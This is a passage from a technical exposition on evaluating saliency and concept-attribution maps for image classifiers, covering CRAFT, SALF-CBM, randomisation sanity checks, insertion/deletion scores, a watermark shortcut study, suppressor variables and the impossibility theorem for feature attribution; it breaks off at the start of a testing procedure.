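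CRAFT's maps also differ from those of concept relevance propagation in that they show where the network detected a concept. The concept's importance for the category is a separate number. CRAFT makes the maps by applying an attribution method such as Grad-CAM to the amount of the concept in the picture. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT found two concepts that most influenced this label, one that looked like dirt and one like ski trousers, which people often wear when clearing snow. An ordinary heat map of the astronaut would not have revealed these concepts.

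Fel and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the concepts by showing them five crops, one of which came from a different concept. Machine-learning experts found the odd one out 70% of the time and other volunteers 61%, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Splitting the concepts further raised these figures to 75% and 67%, although the experts' improvement was not statistically significant. Most concepts therefore seem to have some visible theme, but people often group crops differently from the method. In a separate test, CRAFT helped people predict a classifier's output in two of three tasks.

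### Naming the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model reverses the order by starting from a list of named concepts and making the classifier use them to choose a category. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) introduces SALF-CBM, a version that also keeps a map for each concept.

A language model first lists the most important features of each category, which gives 370 concepts for CUB-200 and 4,741 for ImageNet. The method then draws a red circle at each of 49 positions in every training picture. CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, scores how well each concept matches the circled area. A new layer on top of an existing network learns to reproduce these scores as one 7 by 7 map per concept. The last step pools each map into one number and trains a linear layer to predict the category from these numbers, usually with most of its weights set to zero.

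The contribution of concept m to category l is

S_m = W_ml · c_m

where W_ml is the weight and c_m is the pooled concept value, measured in standard deviations from its average over the training pictures. This makes it possible to represent missing evidence, which an ordinary map of the bird example could not do. If a bird's value for "black mask" is two standard deviations below average and the weight for Cardinal is 0.5, the missing mask contributes −1. The concept's map cannot show where the mask should have been, however.

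Benou and Riklin Raviv report the following accuracies. "Sparse" means that most weights in the last layer are zero.

| Classifier | CUB-200 | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, sparse | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| Earlier bottleneck without maps, sparse | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| SALF-CBM, sparse | 74.35% | 46.73% | 75.32% |
| Original network | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
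| SALF-CBM, not sparse | 76.21% | 49.38% | 76.26% |

The sparse results are impressive because each prediction depends on relatively few concepts. The non-sparse results are less surprising because the concept layer and the last layer are both linear. If the pooling is an average, the two layers together can compute little that an ordinary last layer could not, so matching the original accuracy doesn't show that the concepts have the right names.

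The maps also got 76.9% of pixels correct in a test of outlining objects, compared with 71.3% for Grad-CAM and 73.0% for the best earlier method. For this test, though, Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a version whose concepts were the ImageNet categories, so the result supports its maps of whole objects but is not evidence about maps of features such as a black mask.

Users can also edit a concept map and rerun the last layer. In one case, the model labelled a traffic light "parking meter", and the maps showed that it had mainly detected concepts related to signs. Raising the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" at the traffic light corrected the label. Such edits show how the last layer responds to different concept values, but not what change to the photograph would produce those values.

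It also shows why people still need to check automatic names against the pictures that activate each channel. No single photograph can show the ability to change colour, so the channel given that name must respond to something else that CLIP associates with the phrase. Benou and Riklin Raviv asked 25 people to rate whether names fitted the pictures that most strongly activated a sample of channels, and SALF-CBM's names did better than automatic names for an ordinary network's channels.

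## Testing whether a map reflects the model

A map with signed contributions, sharp edges and named concepts can still be wrong about the classifier. A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, rather than what looks plausible to people. Nobody has a correct map of a large network to compare it with, so researchers test for particular failures. It makes sense to start with the easiest test, which checks whether the map depends on the trained network at all.

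### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Random weights contain nothing learned from the training images, so a map that stays the same cannot be describing what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed because its maps kept showing outlines of the object.

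*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2023) argues against ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomisation. A map of pure noise would rank very high because it changes completely every time. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the activations below them unchanged, so even an accurate map should keep some of its shape.

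The bird example shows the second point. Suppose random weights of 2 for red and −1 for mask replace the Cardinal logit's weights of 1 and 2. The contributions of the head, wing, body and background change from 2, 1, 1.5 and 0 to 0.25, 2, 3 and 0, but the correlation between the two maps is still 0.30. Whatever the new weights are, the background gets 0 and the body gets one and a half times as much as the wing, because the random network's logit does divide that way. A method whose map changed more would do better on the test but describe the random network less accurately. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to reject a method, but the test is a poor way to choose between methods that pass.

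Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, ran a version of the test on photographs of pets. They gave new random weights to ten randomly chosen layers and measured the change as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the old map and the new one. All five attribution methods showed moderate to large changes. For four of the five, the maps of a 101-layer ResNet changed more than those of an 18-layer one. Noisier maps would also change more, so this result doesn't show that the larger network's maps reflect it better. Because the measure uses the absolute value of r, a map whose signs all flipped would count as unchanged.

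Passing the test shows that the weights affect the map, but not that the method uses them correctly. For example, Grad-CAM passes, but in networks without global average pooling it can attribute the score to locations that have no effect on it.

### Insertion and deletion curves

The next test checks the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Deletion replaces pixels with a reference image, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability of the category after each step. Insertion starts from the reference image and restores the pixels in the same order. With N pixels, the two scores are

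deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f(picture with its top k pixels replaced)

insertion = (1/N) Σₖ f(reference image with the top k pixels restored)

where f is the probability and k runs from 1 to N. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. A deletion curve that stays high for many steps means that the map put pixels first that the classifier could do without.

The table shows both tests on the bird example, with the four locations in place of pixels, zeros as the reference and the Cardinal probability as f. The first order ranks the locations by the Cardinal logit map, and the second ranks them by how red they are.

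| Order | Test | 1 location | 2 | 3 | 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, wing, background | Deletion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Head, body, wing, background | Insertion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Body, wing, head, background | Deletion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Body, wing, head, background | Insertion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Both tests correctly rank the first order as better. But any map that puts the head first would score equally well, even if it put the empty background second. The scores also depend only on the order of the regions, not on the size of their contributions. Contributions of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0 score the same as 2, 1.99, 1.98 and 1.97, so a perfect result does not confirm that a region's share is right.

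The scores also depend on the reference image, for the same reasons that removal effects depend on the filling. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, report them separately for each reference. These are some of their results for the predicted category of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures:

| Method | Deletion, black | Deletion, blur | Insertion, black | Insertion, blur |
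|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | 0.323 | 0.456 | 0.550 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.227 | 0.506 | 0.614 |
| MDA | 0.134 | 0.192 | 0.577 | 0.656 |
| TIS | 0.121 | 0.173 | 0.598 | 0.688 |
| AHA | 0.120 | 0.162 | 0.569 | 0.666 |

TIS removes subsets of the transformer's tokens. MDA searches, for each picture, for an order of patches that scores well on insertion and deletion. AHA is Schinagl and colleagues' own method. Changing the reference from black to blur raises the deletion score of Integrated Gradients by 0.071, which is about twice the gap between Integrated Gradients and AHA with a black reference. On insertion, MDA does better than AHA with a black reference but worse with a blurred one.

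Rankings also depend on the rest of the protocol, so a published ranking is hard to interpret without those details. Averaged over three references, TIS has a larger gap between insertion and deletion than MDA, at 0.496 against 0.456. MDA leads by 0.624 to 0.565 under its designers' protocol, which uses 5,000 confidently classified pictures, black for deletion and a blur adapted to each picture for insertion. The pairing of black with blur can't fully explain the reversal, because TIS would still lead if those columns of the table were combined. The choice of pictures or the adapted blur probably accounts for it.

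AHA raises a different problem because Schinagl and colleagues trained it on the scores themselves. It is a second network that takes a picture and a category and produces a map. Its training loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score, plus a penalty for isolated peaks. The scores require sorting the map's values, and a tiny change in one value normally leaves the order unchanged, so the usual training procedure doesn't work. They therefore use a smooth approximation in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. They also rank the cells of a randomly varied grid rather than single pixels, because training on single pixels could find patterns that exploit the classifier's weaknesses instead of finding evidence.

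Such training should produce good insertion and deletion scores, so evidence that the map reflects the model has to come from other tests. AHA does well on a test that fills removed regions from their surroundings, scoring 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS. It comes second to MDA, with 0.471 against 0.497, on another test that takes the map's values into account.

Schinagl and colleagues deleted and inserted pixels for ViT-B/16 using maps from a version of AHA they had trained for ViT-B/32, a transformer with larger patches. The gap between insertion and deletion was 0.650. The version trained for ViT-B/16 reached 0.715, but MDA, which searches on ViT-B/16 itself, reached only 0.624. So maps made for one network can beat maps made for the network under test. Schinagl and colleagues find this plausible because accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar evidence. A high score may show that a map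 marks what classifiers generally use without showing that it describes the particular network being tested.

An explainer can miss something unusual that a classifier has learned. Schinagl and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 with a small white circle in every picture of sunglasses, after which it recognised all the test pictures of sunglasses that had the circle. The existing explainer, AHA, highlighted the ordinary features of sunglasses and missed the circle. Once trained, AHA makes its map without using the classifier, so changing the classifier's weights doesn't change the map for a given category. The circle emerged in the map over one to five rounds of further training on the picture with the new classifier. Randomising the classifier's weights would also have revealed the problem, because the map would have stayed the same.

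### Regions that cannot affect the score

Replacing pixels always leaves some doubt about what the replacement did. Changing the network so that part of the image has no connection to the score avoids this doubt. Any credit a map assigns to that part is then an error, whatever the reference image. The network with a dead zone in its lower rows was a test of this kind, but it needed special training.

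Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found a way to use networks that are already trained. They arrange four confidently classified pictures in a two-by-two grid. An older test runs the whole grid through the network and measures how much of a map's positive credit falls on the right picture:

L = positive credit on the right picture / positive credit on the whole grid

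A map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. The test can penalize a correct map, because the other pictures can also affect the logit being explained. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one picture may raise the logit of the other breed, and a correct map would then assign some contribution to that fur.

In Rao and colleagues' version, DiFull, each picture passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the classification layers, so the other three pictures cannot affect its score. Two opposite corners hold pictures of the same category, to detect methods that mark everything resembling the category whether or not the score depends on it.

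Grad-CAM can give credit to a part of the image that is disconnected from the score being explained. Suppose a channel that responds to dogs has an activation of 3 in two corners, and the score has a gradient of 1 in the first corner and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid and gives the channel a weight of 0.25, so both dogs get 0.75 and L is 0.5. Gradient times activation gives 3 to the first dog and 0 to the second. Rao and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG19 and ResNet-152, where Grad-CAM credited both corners and methods that keep a separate gradient for each location were nearly perfect. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected picture doesn't change the score. RISE did poorly, because a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever a random mask shows it together with pixels that affect the score.

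Any gradient method can easily pass DiFull, because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of zero. The test doesn't measure how a method divides credit among the pixels that affect the output. At the pixel level, the plain gradient is nearly perfect on DiFull, yet on the ordinary connected grid its positive credit is almost as likely to fall outside the right picture as inside it. Rao and colleagues also note that LRP is not guaranteed to pass in principle, because one could construct an equivalent network in which relevance flows into the disconnected pictures.

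Rao and colleagues also found that much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over other methods came from the layer at which it was applied. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients to the pixels, then compare the maps. The Grad-CAM map explains only the last few steps of the network, while the Integrated Gradients map explains all of them, which is much harder. Rao and colleagues applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times activation located the right picture about as well as Grad-CAM did. At the earlier layers, Grad-CAM did badly.

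Some of these ties were to be expected, since Grad-CAM and gradient times activation are nearly the same rule in networks that end in global average pooling and a linear layer. In Schinagl and colleagues' results for ConvNeXt, for example, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM have the same deletion score (0.2748) and the same insertion score (0.6267), so comparing them there could not have shown which is better.

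Some of the remaining difference at the pixel level is fine-grained noise. When Rao and colleagues blurred the Integrated Gradients maps of VGG19, the maps located the right picture better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.3 to 0.78, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same grids. But the strongest blur used a window 257 pixels wide on a grid 448 pixels wide, which is fine enough to find a quarter of the grid but would be too coarse to separate a bird's head from its wing.

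LRP did well at every layer in the configuration that Rao and colleagues mainly used, but far worse with other settings. The main configuration passes relevance only along positive contributions in most of the convolutional layers. Rao and colleagues think this explains much of the result, because L counts only positive credit.

### Overlap with what people marked

Many papers instead compare a map with an object's outline or bounding box. This measures whether the map agrees with a person's annotation, not whether it faithfully reflects the model. Rao and colleagues point out that the comparison assumes the model uses only what lies inside the box, although networks are known to also use context.

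Cedro and Chlebus used outlines to test whether larger networks have better maps. They trained or fine-tuned 11 networks, from ResNet-18 to a transformer with 303 million parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions on pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays. Their first measure is the fraction of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels inside the outline.

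In 48 of their 90 comparisons between network sizes, the differences were not statistically significant. The largest network did best in only 11, and the effects were mostly negligible or small. This is fair evidence against assuming that a bigger classifier comes with better-placed maps. But most of the maps were poorly placed to begin with. A random ranking would score about the fraction of the picture that the outline covers, and many of the scores are not far from that:

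| Pictures | Covered by outline | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.328–0.358 | 0.313–0.458 |
| X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.201–0.235 | 0.195–0.349 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.009–0.024 |

If the maps contain little information about the outlines, comparing network sizes can't reveal much about scale.

Cedro and Chlebus's second measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, averages the fraction of positive credit inside the outline and the fraction of negative credit outside it. They give methods with only positive values a baseline of 0, and describe Grad-CAM's results on pets as clearly above it. But a positive map spread evenly over the picture would score half the fraction of the picture inside the outline, or about 0.15, and the Grad-CAM scores run from 0.155 to 0.225. The measure also assumes that evidence against a category lies outside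 the object. In the bird example, the evidence against Summer Tanager is at the head, so a correct map would score lower for placing negative credit there.

The classifiers for collapsed lungs nevertheless did reasonably well. Most ranked a random diseased lung above a healthy one more than 80% of the time. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the classifiers may rely on cues outside the marked areas, but the maps could also be wrong, or too coarse for an area that covers 1.4% of the picture. For the transformers, the Grad-CAM maps come from the final patch tokens, which reveal little about the decision if the score depends only on the class token.

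A high overlap is just as ambiguous, because a map that always marks the centre of the image would score well on photographs with centred subjects, even if it were made without using the classifier.

### The watermark study

The tests so far check whether a map describes the model. People often want to know, more specifically, whether the model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that went with the label in training but will not in use. In a well-known 2019 case, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. Because the watermark was more common in one category, many people concluded that the map had exposed a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a map would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

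They used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a watermark, a pale, translucent logo with text, to the top of some of them. In the confounded setting, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each had it, and in the third setting, none did. They trained small convolutional networks in each setting and tested them on pictures from all three. The table gives the probability that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, averaged over 25 networks.

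| Training pictures | Confounded test | Balanced test | No watermarks in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row clearly learned the shortcut, because their performance drops from 0.923 to 0.790 when the watermark is no longer associated with dogs. Performance drops less when no picture has a watermark, presumably because removing the watermark makes every picture look slightly more like a cat and so leaves their ranking largely unchanged. The balanced networks perform about equally well on all three tests.

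Clark and colleagues then made maps of the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They used five attribution methods, including Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over random points between the picture and a reference, and Deconvolution, which passes only positive signals backwards through the ReLUs. After taking absolute values, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. The watermark covers about 12% of the pixels, so a ratio of 2 means that it gets about 24% of the total importance. These are the averages for cats:

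| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermarks in training | Same pictures, watermark absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |

All five methods highlight the watermark in every setting, most strongly for the networks that had never seen one in training. A simple edge filter, which uses no network, gives the watermark a ratio of 1.79. Whether the test picture contains the watermark explains 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²). Among networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark was a useful clue in training explains only 2% to 3%. Across all three settings, including the networks that never saw a watermark, training explains 8% to 31%.

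Clark and colleagues conclude that importance mainly reflects how much a structure stands out in the test picture, "largely independent of the actual model". The claim about standing out is well supported for these methods and networks. A map that highlights a watermark is almost no evidence that the network learned the watermark as a shortcut, since the map would probably look much the same if the network hadn't.

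The claim that the maps are independent of the model is harder to accept, because taking absolute values discards the difference one would most expect to find. Suppose the watermark's pixels contribute +3 and −1 to the dog score in a confounded network and +2 and −2 in a balanced one. The watermark adds 2 to the score in the first network and nothing in the second, but the absolute values add up to 4 in both. The signed maps might have distinguished the two networks.

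It is also not obviously wrong for a map to assign importance to a watermark that the network never saw in training. Adding watermarks to half the test pictures lowers those networks' performance from 0.898 to 0.871, so the watermark does affect their scores. One could test whether the maps exaggerate this effect by comparing the importance they assign to the watermark with the change in the score when it is added. Clark and colleagues had the pairs of pictures needed for this test, but they compare only the maps of each pair, not the scores.

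Default settings also affect the result. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour encoding reversed, so that 0 meant white instead of black. The networks performed as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark a lower ratio than the same area without it, as did Integrated Gradients in two of the three settings. The reference here is an input of all zeros, which is a black picture in the first encoding and a white one in the second. A pale watermark is far from black and close to white, so a method that multiplies by the distance from the reference should behave this way. Clark and colleagues infer instead that these methods follow the raw pixel values. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark a higher ratio.

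A second experiment, on animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of whole pictures. All the methods except Deconvolution attributed more to brightness in brighter pictures, regardless of how brightness had been used in training. The reference could explain this too, since zero represented darkness.

The study used small convolutional networks trained on small pictures, and it tested the methods only with default parameters. Clark and colleagues kept the defaults partly for consistency with the 2019 study. They also note that the methods' developers often recommend the defaults and that users rarely have the annotated pictures needed to tune the settings. Using defaults is reasonable for a warning to users, but it does not show how well the methods could do with a carefully chosen reference and with their signs intact. The drop in performance on balanced pictures, rather than the maps,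 revealed the shortcut in this study.

### Suppressor variables

In the balanced setting, the watermark carries no information about whether the animal is a cat or a dog. A good classifier may still have to use the watermark in order to subtract it from the fur underneath. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, meaning that it is unrelated to the category but helps remove noise from another input that is related.

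Let y be 1 for one category and −1 for the other, and let n be noise, such as the brightness of the light. One region of the picture contains the signal plus the noise, and a patch of background contains only the noise:

x₁ = y + n  and  x₂ = n

The score x₁ − x₂ equals y, so it is always correct. But x₂ alone can't be used to predict the category, because n has the same average in both categories.

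If y = 1 and n = 3, then x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. Setting the background to zero raises the score from 1 to 4, and the two regions' shares relative to a reference of zeros are 4 and −3. If n = −3 instead, the score is still 1, but the shares are −2 and 3, so the region with the signal appears to count against the category and the uninformative background appears to support it. Both maps are complete and describe the subtraction correctly, but they would badly mislead someone who took positive credit to mean "typical of this category".

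Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, use a more general version, in which the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier gives the inputs weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

The uninformative input therefore has zero weight only if the two noises are uncorrelated. In photographs, neighbouring pixels share lighting, blur and texture, so suppressors are probably common.

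Researchers disagree about whether crediting a suppressor is an error. The whitening paper describes methods that do so as "erroneously" assigning importance, and the watermark study agrees. On this view, importance requires a statistical association with the category. The argument is that someone who uses a map to look for shortcuts or signs of a disease will follow up the highlighted regions and find nothing where a suppressor was credited. Clark and colleagues add that deletion tests worsen the problem, because removing a suppressor changes the score, so the tests favor methods that credit it.

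Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom implies that x₂ must get some credit, because changing x₂ from 0 to 3 with x₁ fixed at 4 lowers the score from 4 to 1. A map that gave x₂ none would leave out half of the calculation. It would also misrepresent how the score changes with the background, which a user needs to know before moving the classifier to a place with different light.

The second view seems right if a contribution map is supposed to describe the model. The watermark study itself concedes that a model may rightly use a suppressor, and that "correcting" such a model could make it less accurate. The first view does show that a faithful map does not identify which regions carry information about the category. That depends on the data as well as the model, so an attribution function given only one picture and one network cannot determine it.

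One proposed remedy is to whiten the pictures before training, which means transforming the pixels to remove correlations between them. The whitening study tested five such transformations with 16 attribution methods, on tiny pictures of T and L shapes like those Katakam used. Correlated backgrounds made the maps worse at marking the shapes. The three best transformations brought average performance almost back to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds, though the benefit varied widely between methods and networks.

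But each transformation also required a new classifier, so the better maps do not show that the old maps were wrong about the old classifier. A transformation may also just move the subtraction to an earlier step. One of the five transformations replaces each pixel with the part of it that the other pixels cannot predict. In the two-region example, this turns x₁ into y, which a classifier can then use alone. That classifier's map would give the background no credit, although the whole system still subtracts the background from every picture.

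Two measurements can distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut. Changing a region and running the classifier again shows whether the model uses that region. Checking whether the region's content predicts the label across many pictures shows whether it is informative. The watermark predicts the label in the confounded setting but not in the balanced one, yet the five methods' maps barely differed between the two settings.

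## Predicting the model's behaviour from a map

A reader who knows which rule produced a contribution map and reads its colours correctly can sometimes predict how the score will respond to a change in a region without running the classifier again. In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, reducing every activation at a location by a tenth lowers the logit by a tenth of that location's share, or 0.2 for the cardinal's head. For changes to pixels, and for most other networks, even such a reader has no guarantee of predicting the response correctly from the map alone.

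### Two models with the same map

Suppose a score depends on a single region whose strength is 1 in the picture and 0 in the reference image. Faded versions of the region have strengths in between. In model 1, the score equals the strength. In model 2, the score rises to 2 at half strength and then falls to 1 at full strength.

| Strength of the region | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
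| Score, model 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Score, model 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only one region, completeness gives that region the whole difference between the picture's score and the reference's, which is 1 in both models. But weakening the region slightly, to 0.9, lowers model 1's score and raises model 2's. A reader who takes an attribution of 1 to mean "less of this would lower the score" is therefore right about model 1 but wrong about model 2, and can't tell from the map which model produced it. A real classifier could behave like model 2 if a fairly dark mask were typical of cardinals and a very dark one typical of some other bird.

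The attribution correctly predicts that removing the region completely lowers the score by 1 in both models. With the region at full strength, the gradient is 1 in model 1 and −2 in model 2, which shows whether a small change in the region's strength raises or lowers the score. But extending model 2's gradient to complete removal would predict a rise from 1 to 3, when the score actually falls to 0.

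### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the same problem affects every complete and linear attribution method. These methods include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values. Linearity here means that if the score is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would give it alone.

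The proof treats reading a map as a hypothesis test. The reader wants to decide between two claims about the model, such as "weakening this region lowers the score" (the null hypothesis) and "weakening it raises the score" (the alternative). The reader sees only the attributions and applies some rule, which may involve chance, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure the quality of the rule:

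- **Specificity** is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, for whichever such model makes that probability lowest.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, again for the least favourable model.

A perfect rule would score 1 on both. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its output,

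specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A reader who ignores the map and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. The one-region example shows why no rule can do better. If the reader answers "lowers" with probability q on seeing an attribution of 1, the specificity is at most q because of model 1 and the sensitivity is at most 1 − q because of model 2, so their sum is at most 1.

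The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary in both directions around its present value, and the reference lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the reader is asking about, as a black reference image usually does. Second, the set of possible models includes every local behaviour that the reader wants to distinguish, extended outside that range by a piecewise linear function. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models violate it because their behaviour near the picture determines their behaviour everywhere, and most attribution methods describe these models correctly.

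The main step of the proof shows that a model can combine any local behaviour with any attribution. The score follows the chosen behaviour near the picture, then continues along a line whose slope is still free. Linearity allows each feature to be handled separately, and completeness then fixes the feature's attribution as its score in the picture minus its average score over the reference. Changing the slope changes that average without affecting the score near the picture. In the one-region example, model 1 could keep its behaviour near full strength but have a score that rises at lower strengths, reaching 4 at strength 0. The attribution would then be 1 − 4 = −3, although weakening the region slightly would still lower the score. Two models can therefore have opposite local behaviour and the same attribution, so no rule based on the attribution can tell them apart.

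If model 1 were bent so that its score at strength 0 was 1, the region would get an attribution of zero even though the score responds to it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the result. The theorem implies that this inference is not guaranteed to hold in general. The same applies to concluding that a classifier ignores a watermark because a complete and linear map gives the watermark an attribution of zero.

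The theorem shows that a method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does, without making the model's behaviour predictable. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict between requirements, for rankings of strongly correlated features.

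### How often the sign misleads

A pair of awkward models is enough to prove the theorem, so it doesn't show how often a reader would go wrong. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues consider a very simple set of models, with the score

f(x) = axⁿ − x

where x is the feature's strength, n is a fixed whole number of at least 2, and a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The picture has x = 1. The reference is a spread of strengths X for which the average of Xⁿ is between ½ and 1. They conclude that the attribution and the slope at the picture have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time.

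For example, take n = 2 and a = 1, with a reference that is 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half (software often rescales pixel values so that some are negative). The score at the picture is 0 and the average score over the reference is 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64. But the slope at the picture is +1, so strengthening a feature that appears to count against the category would raise the category's score.

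The proof also requires the reference strengths to average zero, a condition missing from the proposition. This matters for images, where most maps use a single reference. How often the signs then disagree depends a good deal on how far the reference is from the picture. With the reference at strength 0, they disagree 15% of the time for n = 2, and the rate rises towards 34% as n grows. At 0.8, close to the picture, the rate for n = 2 is only 2%.

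Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. For images, they trained ten convolutional networks on each of three datasets: handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They took 20 test pictures per network, sampled pixels from each, and varied one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They tried to tell from the attribution whether raising or lowering the pixel would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel.

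SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to random guessing on both tasks. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. On tabular data, such as measurements of wine, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on such data may be simpler.

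The gradient's failure on images is surprising, because it provably gives perfect answers to questions about sensitivity when the changes are small enough. The 10% change may have been too large, or single pixels may have affected the output too little for a reliable comparison. With smaller changes, rounding sometimes left the output exactly the same. The image results are therefore weaker evidence against particular methods than they first appear.

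### Objections to the theorem

Under the definitions of specificity and sensitivity, one possible network is enough to make a rule fail, even if the rule works for every network ever trained. The proof provides infinitely many such networks, but training may rarely produce them. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on completeness and linearity alone, so anyone relying on a map needs a further reason to think the classifier is not one of these networks.

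Single pixels are also an odd test of maps that people read by region, since hardly anyone uses a heat map to predict the effect of slightly lightening one pixel. The theorem extends to groups of features, so it applies to regions too, but the image experiments don't show how well regional totals would predict the model's behaviour in practice.

A more fundamental objection is that the test uses small changes to judge methods that compare the picture with a distant reference. On this view, Integrated Gradients correctly measured the difference between presence and absence in the one-region example, but the reader had asked about the effect of a small change. Elisha and colleagues warn of a similar mismatch when a map compares one pair of categories and the reader has another pair in mind.

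This objection is right about the example, but it supports predicting from maps less than it seems to. The earlier two-region cases showed that we can't tell from equal shares what removing either region would do, even if removing it means setting it to the reference the map used. Completeness guarantees only how far the score would fall if every region were set to the reference at once, and we can find that by running the classifier twice, without a map.

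Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose dropping completeness. The theorem does not apply to a method without that property, but this alone is no evidence that a reader can predict anything from the method's maps.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. They prove how many runs are enough for one kind of question. Suppose the score cannot change faster than L times the change in a feature, and the reader wants to know whether raising the feature by up to δ can raise the score by at least ε. Try n random values in that range, and answer "yes" if the score ever rises. The rule never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

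1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

When several features vary independently, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is raised to the power of the number of features, so the number of runs needed grows very quickly. For ten pixels of a watermark, with L = 1, changes of up to 5% and a response of at least 1%, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes the largest response is not near the edge of the range. If the score responds only when all ten pixels are close to their maximum change, the chance of finding the response in one run falls from 0.4¹⁰ to 0.2¹⁰, and the test needs more than 20 million runs.

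Testing a region as a whole usually takes far fewer settings. If one dial fades all ten pixels together, three evenly spaced settings are enough to detect the same response, since any rise of 1% must extend at least 1% of the dial's range to either side. Fewer settings are needed because the dial tests fewer combinations of pixel changes, so it would miss a response that occurs only when some pixels get lighter and others darker. The limit on speed is also a strong assumption, because an ordinary network's limit is usually unknown and may be far above 1.

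For one region of one picture, the procedure could be:

1. Choose the score, such as the Cardinal logit minus the Summer Tanager logit, and decide how large a change in it would matter.
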